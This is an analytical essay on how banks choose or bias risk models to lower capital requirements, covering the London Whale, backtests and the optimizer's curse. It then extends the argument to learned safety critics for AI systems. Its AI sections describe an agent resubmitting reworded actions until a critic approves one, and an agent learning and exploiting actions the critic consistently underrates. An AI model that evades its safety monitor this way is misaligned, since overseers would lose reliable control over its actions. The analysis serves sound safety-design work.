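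*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, found that banks using the softer simulation method reported lower market risk but had higher actual risk, so their lower VaR did not reflect safer portfolios. The results for the other two choices, long histories and the √10 shortcut, are less settled. An early version, *Risk Modelling* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2019), concluded that both could help distressed banks report a lower or less accurate VaR, while the later version treats both as the more cautious options. The result for Monte Carlo deserves the most trust because the early version also linked more elaborate modeling to more careful estimates.

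### When an optimistic model pays

In *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2015), the economist Jean-Edouard Colliard builds a mathematical model of a bank that chooses its risk model with capital requirements in mind. The bank has a fixed amount of equity and borrows the rest of its money from insured depositors, who accept the safe interest rate however risky the bank is. The plausible risk models range from optimistic to conservative, and each gives a full probability distribution for the share of loans that will fail. The bank knows which one is correct, while the regulator knows only how likely each is to be correct. The bank's owners can't lose more than they put in, and the bank has to cut the interest rate it charges to lend more.

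As a simplified example, suppose the bank has equity of 8 and earns 1 on every 100 it lends. The correct model gives a capital requirement of 8%, so the bank can lend 100. An optimistic model gives 6%, so the bank can lend 133 and earn an extra 0.33. If developing and defending the optimistic model costs 0.2, the bank will use it. Now suppose the regulator makes the requirement less sensitive to the bank's model, so that the optimistic model lowers it only to 7%. The bank can then lend 114 and earn an extra 0.14, which is less than the optimistic model costs.

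Colliard concludes that when a regulator can't impose penalties, the capital requirement should still depend on reported risk, but less strongly than it would if the regulator could observe the risk directly. The regulator deliberately gives up some accuracy because a requirement that follows the bank's report closely gives the bank more reason to distort it.

In Colliard's model, a regulator does better if it can impose penalties. If a bank must pay when its losses would have been very unlikely under the risk model it reported, honest reporting becomes its best choice. Penalties stop working when the plausible risk models give similar predictions for ordinary years and differ only about disasters. By the time losses are large enough to show that the bank's model was too optimistic, the bank has failed and cannot pay the penalty. Colliard considers a few remedies, including promising to rescue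 only banks that reported conservative models and setting capital requirements so high that every bank survives long enough to pay.

In this model, a simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets can make matters worse. The ratio restricts the safest banks, whose risk-based requirements are lower than the ratio. They lend less, so interest rates rise. Extra lending then becomes more profitable for riskier banks, which the ratio doesn't restrict, and more of them switch to optimistic models.

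These results depend on the bank knowing the correct model, which is often doubtful. Colliard cites Goldman Sachs, which in August 2007 had several losses in a row that were 25 standard deviations from normal according to its models. Under the models' assumptions, such a loss should occur once in 10^135 years. The models were obviously wrong, but we can't tell from the losses whether anyone at the firm knew this beforehand.

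### The London Whale

Documents show what staff at one bank, JPMorgan Chase, wanted from a new model. In 2012 the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades so large that they became known as the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed the bank's emails and interviewed staff. Its chairman, Carl Levin, summarized the findings in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter to regulators.

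The trades came from the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The branch held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the creditworthiness of groups of companies. In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. In December Javier Martin-Artajo, the office's head of credit and equity trading, proposed getting most of the reduction by changing the models. He estimated that changing three of them would cut risk-weighted assets by $7 billion, and that changing the positions would cut them by $2 billion.

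Work on a new VaR model was already under way. In the early summer of 2011, Martin-Artajo had asked Patrick Hagan, the office's senior quantitative analyst, for a model that gave lower results. The staff had a reasonable argument for one, because the existing model looked too cautious for the 2011 portfolio. If it had been accurate, losses would have exceeded the daily VaR on about five days in 100, or about a dozen times in a year of trading, but they hadn't done so once in the previous year.

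For four days running in January 2012, the office's VaR exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the entire bank. The office was allowed to hold its positions only if its VaR was within the limit, and it could have got back under by selling some of them. Instead, its staff hurried the new model through approval and told senior managers to expect a 44% drop in VaR. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model while questions about how it worked were still unanswered. On the model's first day in use, VaR fell by 50%.

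The office could now buy more, and over the first three months of 2012 the face value of its portfolio tripled, from about $51 billion to $157 billion. This larger portfolio would have exceeded both limits under the old model but never did under the new one. JPMorgan published a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. It later recalculated the figure with the old method and got $129 million, as GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* (2012) recounts. The bank did not mention the change of method when it first published its results in April.

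Part of the drop was a mistake. Staff made errors typing trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and their repeated corrections to the formulas caused further problems. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), JPMorgan's own report on the loss found a formula error that lowered the VaR. The magazine CFO adds that the bank's internal reviewers had found the spreadsheet process "error prone", yet the bank never automated it. The bank emphasized such failures in its account. According to the summary of GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, operational errors in the new model hid the losses.

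The errors are real, but the motive still matters. Hagan told the subcommittee that he built the model in two months, under pressure. An error that lowered the VaR gave the office the result it had asked for, and the error stayed in place for about four months. If an error had doubled the VaR instead, the office would have been over its limit again and people would have looked for the cause.

Another of the bank's models gave a very different result. JPMorgan used it to estimate, with 99% confidence, the office's loss in a terrible year. At the end of February 2012 the estimate reached $6.3 billion, having risen more than 300% in under seven weeks. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but the eventual loss came very close to it. The near match was partly luck, because a loss of that size should occur only once in a hundred years, so Levin is generous to treat it as proof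 of the model's accuracy. Still, the model correctly showed that the risk had risen sharply, and it did so before the very large purchases of late March.

In March Hagan also proposed a way to reduce the capital requirement without changing any model. The office's derivatives were divided between two models, and the requirement depended on which model covered each position. He suggested dividing the positions in whatever way made the total lowest, and called the split "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations". Several colleagues told him not to put such things in an email. Analysts at the bank then helped him work out the split. The bank let the office choose the initial split with the lowest capital requirement, as long as each position stayed under the same model afterwards.

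JPMorgan went back to the old VaR model in May, and the office's VaR nearly doubled. In September the bank introduced a third model, which lowered VaR by about 20%. By December the loss had passed $6.2 billion, in a year when credit markets were fairly calm. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected. The regulator made JPMorgan recalculate its risk-weighted assets, and they went up.

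### A calm stretch of history

A bank can lower its risk estimate without changing its model by changing the data. Suppose it holds shares worth 100 million and uses historical simulation to calculate a 99% VaR, which losses may exceed on 1% of the days in the data. The last 300 trading days were calm, and their four largest daily falls were 2.4%, 2.1%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The 300 days before that were turbulent, and their seven largest falls were 6.2%, 5.5%, 4.9%, 4.4%, 4.1%, 3.8% and 3.6%. If the bank uses all 600 days, losses may exceed the VaR on six of them, so the VaR is the seventh-largest loss, 3.6 million. If it uses only the last 300 days, losses may exceed the VaR on three of them, so the VaR is the fourth-largest loss, 1.8 million.

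Multiplying by √10 and by three gives a capital charge of 17 million with the short history and 34 million with the long one. Both calculations use the same portfolio and genuine prices. A risk manager could defend the short history by arguing that markets have changed since the turbulence, or the long one by arguing that calm periods end.

When a crisis begins, a long data history can give a lower VaR than a short one because it adjusts more slowly. Mariathasan and colleagues use this to explain why banks with more than a year of data had more exceptions than others in 2008 and 2009. A bank that wanted the lowest VaR at all times would therefore have to keep switching between short and long histories. GlobalCapital called changes to the period of historical data a "favourite ploy" of banks during the crisis, but named no bank that had made one. Of the 17 banks Mariathasan and colleagues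 studied, only Morgan Stanley switched between using exactly one year of data and using more, and it did so in 2019. The study's measure would miss a change from five years to two, so the claim may still be true of some banks, but these data offer it little support.

PDs depend on the chosen years in the same way. If 0.5% of a group of borrowers default in each of four good years and 3% in a recession year, a model trained on all five years gives a PD of 1%, while one trained only on the good years gives 0.5%. For the corporate loan in the earlier example, the lower PD reduced the capital requirement by about a quarter.

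### What a loan officer doesn't write down

Some of what a bank knows about a borrower never appears in the borrower's accounts. A loan officer may have noticed that the finance director keeps changing, or that the founder's children are fighting over the company. Economists call this soft information. A PD model can use it only if somebody records it, usually as a grade for management quality.

Suppose 1,000 companies have similar accounts, and that such companies default at a rate of 0.5% a year. Their loan officers know that 100 of them have poor managers. Those 100 have a true PD of 2.3%, and the other 900 have a true PD of 0.3%. If the officers grade the management of every company, the model's PDs average 0.5%, which is correct. If they give the 900 good grades and leave the grade blank for the other 100, everything in the files is still true, but the model gives the 900 a PD of 0.3%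 and the 100 a PD of 0.5%, the average for companies with similar accounts. The PDs then average 0.32%, which is more than a third too low.

A supervisor would have trouble detecting this, because a blank grade looks the same whether the officer had no information or withheld it. The evidence that banks do it is therefore indirect. Withholding information would explain both the low PDs on new German loans and the interest rates that Plosser and Santos found at weakly capitalized banks.

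### Testing a model against the wrong profits

Banks also choose the data for testing a model. A one-day VaR estimates what the positions held at the close of one day could lose by the close of the next, so a backtest should use the profit or loss on those positions. A trading desk's actual result also includes customer fees and commissions, and gains from trades made during the day. If the positions lose 5 million and the desk collects 2 million in fees, the recorded loss is 3 million. With a VaR of 4 million, the loss on the positions would count as an exception, but the recorded loss does not.

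Steady fees can hide a large error in a bank's VaR. Suppose daily results on a desk's positions follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million. The correct 99% VaR is 23.3 million. If the desk also earns 5 million in fees every day, the recorded loss exceeds 23.3 million on only about 2 days in 1,000 instead of 10. The bank could report a VaR of 18.3 million, more than a fifth too low, and still show the expected number of exceptions.

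Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, looked for this practice in the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks from 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks tested their models with clean data. Only 7.1% removed fees and commissions, and 28.2% removed intraday trading results. Banks that used clean data averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 in the whole sample. Under the Basel Committee's standard, 23.5% of models failed with clean data, and 10.8% failed with data that included both fees and intraday trading. The researchers estimate, in what they call a rough calculation, that the lower penalties save an average bank up to 17% of its capital for market risk.

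Clean data were more common among the largest banks and in Europe, so the raw comparison partly reflects bank size and location. The difference in exceptions remained after the researchers adjusted for each bank's characteristics, its VaR method and market conditions.

Extra income can add exceptions as well as remove them, because trading within the day makes results more variable. The Spanish bank La Caixa published backtests both with clean data and with all income included. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean data and three with all income. In 2008, when markets were far more volatile, the counts were five and nine.

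Regulators had allowed all this. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that such income would contaminate the test, but US regulators adopted a rule that defined an exception by the bank's full trading result. European law let national authorities decide. In 2006 US regulators proposed excluding fees and commissions. Most of the leading US banks agreed that this made more sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

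### Whether the choice follows the benefit

A bank that wanted an accurate estimate could have made almost any of these choices, so a single choice rarely reveals its motive. A better test is whether the choice varies with the benefit of a lower estimate. In Colliard's model, a bank that makes honest mistakes uses the risk model it believes in, regardless of how much it would gain from a lower estimate. A strategic bank turns to optimistic models when they become more profitable but no more accurate, which happens when demand for loans rises, when the regulator raises capital requirements, or when the requirements become more sensitive to reported risk.

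The link between low equity and softer VaR methods is evidence of this kind. It could also have an innocent explanation, since Monte Carlo is demanding and a weak bank may lack the staff for it. A lack of staff can't explain the results for the ten-day estimate, where weak banks used the √10 shortcut less even though it is the easier option. But those results are less reliable than the others.

Mariathasan and colleagues also studied supervision. Of the 252 model changes they found that banks had disclosed and supervisors had approved, about 60% lowered capital requirements. Banks with little equity were less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. The researchers suspect that supervisors rejected some of the looser models these banks wanted, but they can't confirm this because the data don't include rejected applications. In countries with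 more supervisors per bank, strong and weak banks differed less in their simulation method and length of history, but more in how they calculated the ten-day estimate.

JPMorgan's new model clearly fails the test. The argument that the old model was too cautious rested on a year without exceptions. That argument would have been just as strong a few months earlier or later, but the approval came while the office was over its limit, and the staff promoted the new model by citing how much it would lower VaR.

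The evidence is different for contaminated test data, which include fees. If banks had included fees to save capital, some banks with clean data should have started including them when the crisis made exceptions frequent and capital scarce. The share of banks with clean data stayed about the same from 2005 to 2008, which suggests that banks included fees more because it was convenient and the rules allowed it than because they had calculated the benefit. But this kind of comparison can detect a bias only if some banks gain more from it than others, or gain more at some times, and act on the difference. It can't detect a bias that nearly every bank shares all the time, and more than nine in ten of these banks used contaminated data.

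## Selection and optimization against an imperfect risk estimate

A bank can avoid all the practices described so far and still take more risk than it estimates. Even if it builds its model honestly and the model is right on average, some estimates will be too low and others too high. These random errors cancel out across a large portfolio when the estimates don't affect what the bank does. They stop canceling when a low estimate allows the bank to act, because it then acts more often on estimates that are too low, even if nobody knows which ones they are. If somebody does know, or can keep trying until a low estimate turns up, the actual risk exceeds the estimate by even more.

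### A cautious critic that approves too much risk

Suppose an AI system could take 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 have a 1% chance of causing harm and 100 have a 10% chance. A risk critic rates every action at either 1% or 10%, gives the wrong rating to one in five actions of each kind, and approves whatever it rates at 1%.

| | Rated 1% and approved | Rated 10% and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a 1% chance of harm | 720 | 180 |
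| Actions with a 10% chance of harm | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 740 | 260 |
| Average chance of harm | 1.24% | 3.77% |

Over all 1,000 actions, the critic's average rating is 3.34%, while the true average risk is 1.9%. The critic overstates the average because there are nine times as many safe actions to overrate as dangerous ones to underrate. But the 740 approved actions carry an average risk of 1.24%, about a quarter more than their rating. An action needs the lowest rating to be approved, so any error among the approved actions must be an underestimate. The overestimates are all among the blocked actions, so they don't offset the underestimates among the approved ones.

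The critic is still useful, since the average risk without it would be 1.9%. But anyone who checked it by comparing its average rating with the average risk of all proposed actions would conclude that it was too strict.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) described a general version of this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true values are, the chosen option will on average turn out no better than its estimate, and usually worse. Likewise, the option with the lowest estimated risk will on average be at least as risky as its estimate, and usually riskier.

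A short proof appears in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In terms of risk, it compares the chosen option with the one that is truly safest:

- The true risk of the chosen option is at least the true risk of the safest option.
- The estimate for the chosen option is at most the estimate for the safest option, or the decision-maker would have picked the safest one.
- So the true risk minus the estimate is at least as large for the chosen option as for the safest one.
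- For the safest option, that difference is zero on average, because its estimate is unbiased. For the chosen option, it must therefore average zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much they differ. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Suppose a bank estimates the PDs of ten companies, each with a true PD of 1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.69%.

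Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and with gaps of three standard deviations it almost disappears. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it understated how persistent the curse is.

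The theorem doesn't cover the critic in the example, because the critic's ratings are biased and it approves every action rated below a threshold instead of picking one winner. The ratings average 2.8% for the safe actions and 8.2% for the dangerous ones, so they are biased in both directions. The mechanism is still the same. Even if the estimates were unbiased, those that fell below the threshold would on average understate the risk, because an estimate is more likely to pass when its error makes it too low.

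Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with what the decision-maker already knew. In the example, the designer would replace the 1% rating with 1.24%. Ben-Haim objects that this requires probabilities the decision-maker may not have. The 1.24% figure is correct only while one proposed action in ten is dangerous. If that share rose to three in ten, the approved actions would carry a risk of 1.87%, even though the critic's error rate had not changed.

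The winner's curse, a possible reason for the low PDs on new German loans, is selection of the same kind.

### Ten tries instead of one

Now suppose the system may submit each action in ten versions, worded or arranged differently, and needs approval for only one. Suppose also that the critic's errors on the versions are independent. A safe action is almost always approved. A dangerous action is blocked only if the critic rejects all ten versions, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The critic therefore approves 989 actions, 89 of them dangerous, and the average risk of the approved actions is about 1.81%, almost as high as with no critic.

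This can happen without anyone intending it, if a program simply rewords a blocked command and tries again. The damage comes from using only the most favorable of the ten ratings, which together contain more information than one. If an action were allowed only when the critic approved at least six of its ten versions, the approved actions would carry a risk of about 1.01%, lower than with a single try.

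Retries raise the risk less when the critic's errors are correlated. If the critic gives all ten versions of an action the same rating, retrying leaves the risk at 1.24%. If half of the actions get the same rating every time and the other half get independent ratings, the risk is about 1.57%.

But correlated errors also follow a pattern that an agent can learn. Suppose the 20 dangerous actions that the critic underrates all involve backup files, and it underrates them every time. An agent that knows this can propose only those actions, and the critic will approve all of them even though they carry a risk of 10%. A system trained by trial and error against a learned critic can learn to exploit such a weakness without anyone pointing it out.

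### Portfolios chosen for low measured risk

Investors who look for the safest portfolio run into the same problem. In *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, MacRae and Watkins compare it with a golf tournament. If a hundred players of similar ability play one round, the winner is probably good but almost certainly lucky, so the winning score is a poor forecast of that player's next score. Similarly, a portfolio chosen because it had the lowest risk in past data was probably lucky too, so its past risk is a poor forecast of its future risk.

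They measured the effect with artificial returns for 5 to 50 equally volatile, uncorrelated assets. They scaled every portfolio to a true volatility of 5%, so one could look safer than another only by luck. They then selected the portfolio with the lowest measured volatility. With ten observations per asset, its measured volatility was about 30% too low. With two, its true volatility was 2.5 to 3.5 times the measured one.

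Their example with real data is more extreme. Using five years of monthly returns on 50 currencies, they built the portfolio with the lowest volatility, which was 0.26%. In later data its volatility was 7.43%, almost 29 times as high. The volatility of the riskiest portfolio rose only from 51% to 52%. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap for the safest portfolio, because currencies sometimes behave differently after a government abandons a peg. But with only 60 observations for 50 currencies, a very large error was likely even without such changes.

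More data reduce the problem slowly. For an investor choosing among 500 assets with four years of daily returns, *Second Order Risk* (2009) finds that correcting for this effect doubles the predicted standard deviation. *Compound Wishart Matrices and Noisy Covariance Matrices* (2013) shows that noisy data change the risk of an optimized portfolio by a factor of 1/√(1 − n/T), for n assets and T observations. With 500 assets and about 1,000 trading days, the factor is 1.41. The chosen portfolio is 1.41 times as risky as the truly safest one, and the safest one is itself 1.41 times as risky as the estimate. Multiplied together, the two factors give the doubling.

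Few traders minimize risk by computer, but MacRae and Watkins argue that a VaR limit makes them do something similar. A trader whose bonus depends on profit looks for trades with a high expected return and a low VaR. Some of those trades are safe, but others have a low VaR only because the estimate is wrong. MacRae and Watkins conclude that a bank should never set a trader's limit purely as a VaR calculated from historical data.

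### Traders who know where the estimate is wrong

A trader may also know which estimates are wrong. Suppose two currencies each move by about 1% a day. In the bank's data they have a correlation of 0.5, because both central banks followed the dollar until last month. The true correlation is now zero. A trader buys 10 million of one and sells 10 million of the other. According to the bank's data, gains on one will partly offset losses on the other, so the standard deviation is 100,000 a day and the 99% VaR is 233,000. The true figures are 141,000 and 329,000. Under a VaR limit of 233,000, the trader can take 41% more risk than the bank intended.

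Ju and Pearson (1998) analyzed this problem in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*. They assume that a bank estimates the volatilities and correlations of its assets from past data and uses the resulting VaR to limit its traders. Because the data are historical, a trader often understands the errors in the estimates and can choose portfolios whose VaR is too low. In the published version, they call this a way to "game" the risk measurement system. They also consider traders who don't know the errors but use the same estimates to pursue some goal, such as a portfolio with low measured risk. Under all three assumptions about the trader's motives and behavior, VaR was too low on average, and in some circumstances the bias was very large.

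The experiment with artificial returns gives an idea of how much risk a trader could hide. Since every portfolio had the same true risk, a fully informed trader who wanted to hide as much risk as possible would choose the one with the lowest measured risk. Such a trader could typically take 2.5 to 3.5 times the risk that the limit was meant to allow with two observations per asset, and about 1.4 times with ten. Real traders know less than that, and banks have other controls, such as limits on which securities a desk may hold.

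These calculations show what a trader could do but include no data on how often traders do it. The London Whale documents contain one clear case of a search, Patrick Hagan's proposal to split positions between two models.

### Losses beyond the limit

A VaR limit can make large losses worse even if the risk estimate has no error. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro showed this in 2001, in a model that Meral (2019) restates in *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio*. In the model, a risk-averse investor knows all the probabilities exactly, trades continuously until a fixed date, and can insure against any outcome. The VaR limit caps the chance of ending below a given level of wealth at, say, 1%.

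The investor has to choose which 1% of outcomes to leave uninsured, and the cheapest choice is the worst ones. Insurance against a general collapse costs the most because everybody wants money in a collapse. The investor therefore insures against only moderate losses and pays for that insurance by accepting less wealth in both the good outcomes and the worst ones. Basak and Shapiro proved that, for a standard family of preferences, expected extreme losses are at least as high with the limit as without it.

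The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the case. Suppose an investor has wealth of 100, logarithmic utility and a preferred portfolio with a volatility of 40% a year, and the interest rate is zero. Without a limit, the investor has a 22% chance of ending the year below 80. A VaR limit cuts that chance to 1%. But final wealth is about 7% lower in all outcomes where the investor isn't relying on the insurance, and the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes rises from 62.4 to 65.0. Under the limit, the investor also never ends the year with between 40 and 80, so any loss of more than 20 is at least 60.

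In this example, most people would think the limit worthwhile. *Preference-fitting Framework* (2026) likewise emphasizes that the constrained portfolio protects the investor in bad markets at a small cost in good ones. The extra loss in the tail matters more to a bank's creditors, who bear it once the capital is gone. Basak and Shapiro's limit also applies only to wealth on the final date. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) note later research in which VaR limits worked better because the bank kept recalculating VaR with new information, as banks do in practice.

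Armstrong and Brigo consider a trader to whom very large losses matter little more than large ones, since the most a trader can lose is a job and a reputation. They show that in many standard market models, a limit on either VaR or expected shortfall does not restrain such a trader. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%, and the Basel Committee endorsed it as a replacement for VaR in 2012–2013.

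A trader can get around a limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, by insuring rarer and worse disasters. Suppose the trader sells insurance that pays out 100 million in a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected payout is 100,000, and the insurance adds 10 million to expected shortfall. Insurance that pays out 1 billion with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has the same expected payout and adds the same 10 million. But buyers pay more, relative to the expected payout, for protection against rarer and worse disasters. In the model this premium rises without limit, so the trader can earn any amount while expected shortfall stays the same. Real buyers would eventually doubt that the seller could pay, so the result is an extreme case.

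### The riskiest loans with the same rating

A rating can be accurate and still leave out a risk that matters to the bank. Two companies may each have a true PD of 1%, but one fails at random times and the other fails mainly in recessions. A bank with many loans to companies of the second type will lose more in a bad year. The IRB formula gives both companies the same asset correlation, 0.193. If the second company's true correlation is 0.30, its stressed PD is 22.4% instead of 14.0%, and the capital requirement is only about 60% of what it should be.

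*Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives* (Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos, 2018) models which banks exploit this gap. In the model, the government insures a bank's deposits for a premium that doesn't depend on how closely the bank's losses track the economy. The capital requirement depends on ratings that reflect only average default losses. Investors demand a higher interest rate on loans that fail in recessions, so a bank that picks those loans earns more without needing more capital. A bank with valuable future business (charter value) holds plenty of capital because it has too much to lose by failing. A bank with little charter value holds as little capital as it can and picks the loans with the most recession risk.

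Interest rates reflect a risk that ratings miss, as the model requires. Iannotta and colleagues measured each company's debt beta, which is how closely the value of its debt follows the market as a whole. Among 3,924 corporate bonds from 1999 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in beta raised the interest rate by 0.14 percentage points at the same rating, nearly as much as the 0.16 points investors charged for a rating one notch worse.

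They then examined the syndicated loans of 165 US banks. Banks whose capital ratio was one standard deviation lower held loans with an average beta 13.7% higher. They also earned about 0.05 percentage points more interest than other banks on loans with the same rating. The interest difference is better evidence of selection within a rating, because the comparison of betas doesn't adjust for ratings. In a separate sample of banks with traded shares and credit derivatives, a one-standard-deviation drop in charter value was associated with a 14.2% higher beta for the bank's assets as a whole.

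These effects are moderate for one bank, but they increase many banks' exposure to the same losses. Iannotta and colleagues calculate that if every bank had a 3% chance of failing, a 14.2% increase in beta would raise the share of banks failing in a once-in-a-thousand-years crisis from 8% to 9%.

The study doesn't prove that the ratings caused the banks' choices. Large US banks didn't move to IRB until 2014, and for most of the period a corporate loan required the same capital whatever its rating. As Iannotta and colleagues argue, examiners had long used ratings to judge banks' assets, but a weakly capitalized bank under Basel I would also have had reason to look for high interest rates.

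### When many parties use the same model

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. A risk estimate is useful because of one such regularity, that things with low estimates are usually safer. In the critic example, a rating of 1% meant a risk of 1.24% when the system had one try and 1.81% when it had ten, because the system used the same critic's ratings differently.

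In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), the economist Jón Daníelsson applied Goodhart's law to bank regulation and argued that using a risk model can change the risk itself. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of market risk affects what it predicts, because people buy or sell in response and move prices. Past data come from a time when market participants acted for many different reasons, so they are no longer a good guide if regulation gives participants the same reason to sell at the same time.

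Suppose ten banks each hold 100 million of a bond whose price moves by about 1% a day, and each has a VaR limit that allows exactly this position. If volatility rises to 1.25%, each bank must cut its position to 80 million, so together they sell 200 million. If those sales raise volatility to 1.5%, each bank must cut to 67 million, and together they sell another 133 million. Each model measures the latest volatility correctly, but none includes the sales that its result will cause. If only one of the ten banks had such a limit, it would sell 20 million, and the market would probably absorb that.

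The 1996 capital requirement was too slow to cause such sales by itself. It normally followed a sixty-day average, so if VaR doubled overnight, the charge rose by less than 2% the next day. Banks' internal limits react immediately and are a more likely cause. Shared models can also lead to similar positions long before a crisis. MacRae and Watkins warn that if a bank's VaR understates the risk of some trade, all its traders will tend to make that trade, and the same risk will appear in accounts that look separate.

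A risk critic shared by many AI systems would have a similar effect even if no system influenced another. Suppose 1,000 systems each propose the same dangerous action, and critics miss such actions one time in five. If each system has its own critic and the errors are independent, about 200 of the actions go ahead, and almost never more than 250. If all the systems use one critic that gives them all the same answer, the average is still 200, but there is a one-in-five chance that all 1,000 go ahead.

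## Learned risk critics in reinforcement learning

In the earlier examples, the critic's error rate stayed the same whatever the AI system did. In reinforcement learning, the critic and the system it controls usually learn at the same time, and the system's choices determine which examples the critic learns from.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success at the task. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many methods also train a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward will follow from an action. A safety critic is a risk critic that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure, immediately or later.

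### Failures that lie several steps ahead

A robot's step toward a ledge may be harmless in itself, so a useful risk estimate has to include what is likely to happen next. Safety critics usually do this with a recursive equation. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure after the agent takes action a in state s. The action leads to a new state s′, where the policy picks the next action a′. Then:

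Q(s, a) = average of [ c + (1 − c) × γ × Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the action caused a failure and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of falling on its next step and, if it survives, a 20% chance on the step after that. Without the discount, the risk is 10% + 90% × 20%, or 28%. The true 20% is unknown during training, so the equation uses the critic's own current estimate of it. Repeated updates pass the information about a fall back to the steps that led to it.

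Because of the discount, even a perfectly trained critic of this kind underestimates the probability of failure, especially when the failure is many steps away. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used the common value of 0.99 for γ and runs of 500 steps. At that value, a failure that is certain to happen 100 steps later counts as a risk of 37%, and one that is certain to happen at the end of a 500-step run counts as less than 1%.

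A simpler critic predicts only whether a failure will happen soon. It can learn this from what happened after each action, without relying on its own estimates, but it gives no warning of later dangers.

### Risk gating

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, built a controller around a critic that predicts near-term failures. They tested it mainly on insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller has to choose a dose without seeing meals or how much food the patient has absorbed. Every three minutes it goes through these steps:

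1. It summarizes the last 24 minutes, including the glucose reading and its trend, the previous dose and the insulin still active in the body.
2. It estimates the near-term risk of each possible dose, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It rules out every dose with an estimated risk above 0.25.
4. It gives the most valuable of the remaining doses.
5. If no dose passes, it gives the one with the lowest estimated risk.

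The value in the fourth step also depends on the risk estimate. Five critics each estimate the future reward from a dose, and the controller combines the highest and lowest of their estimates. If the estimated risk is ρ, the combined value is (1 − ρ) × the highest estimate + ρ × the lowest. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Dose | Estimated risk | Highest value | Lowest value | Combined value | Result |
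|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5 | 3 | 4.94 | Allowed |
| Small | 8% | 7 | 5 | 6.84 | Allowed |
| Medium | 22% | 9 | 4 | 7.90 | Chosen |
| Large | 40% | 12 | 2 | 8.00 | Blocked |

Now suppose the risk critic wrongly gives the large dose a risk of 20%. This underestimate favors the dose in three ways. The dose passes the threshold and its combined value rises from 8 to 10, so the controller chooses it. The dose also earns more reward in training, because the controller subtracts a multiple of the estimated risk from the reward it learns from.

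Because of the fifth step, the controller always acts, even when every available action is high-risk. That is reasonable for insulin, where giving no dose also has consequences, but a software agent can often stop and ask a person instead.

### What the gate achieved

Liu and colleagues trained the controller on a month of simulated data for each patient and tested it on the following 14 days. They compared it with other controllers, including PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) and a planning method that tracks the probabilities of hidden states such as unabsorbed food. The table gives the share of time patients spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, below 70 and above 180.

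| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: too low | Adults: too high | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: too low | Adolescents: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Planning | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |

Risk gating kept patients' glucose in range for longer than any other method, and it needed about a tenth of the planning method's computing time. But adults spent nearly twice as much time with low glucose under risk gating as under PPO, which had no gate. Their time in range improved because they spent less time with high glucose. The differences in low glucose are also uncertain, because the study used only ten virtual patients and results varied widely among them. The learned critic was not solely responsible for safety, since fixed rules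 also withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low or falling.

In two simulated navigation tasks, the gate reduced safety violations by 66% and 62% compared with PPO, but it also reduced the reward by 53% and 57%. Some other methods had far fewer violations but earned almost no reward.

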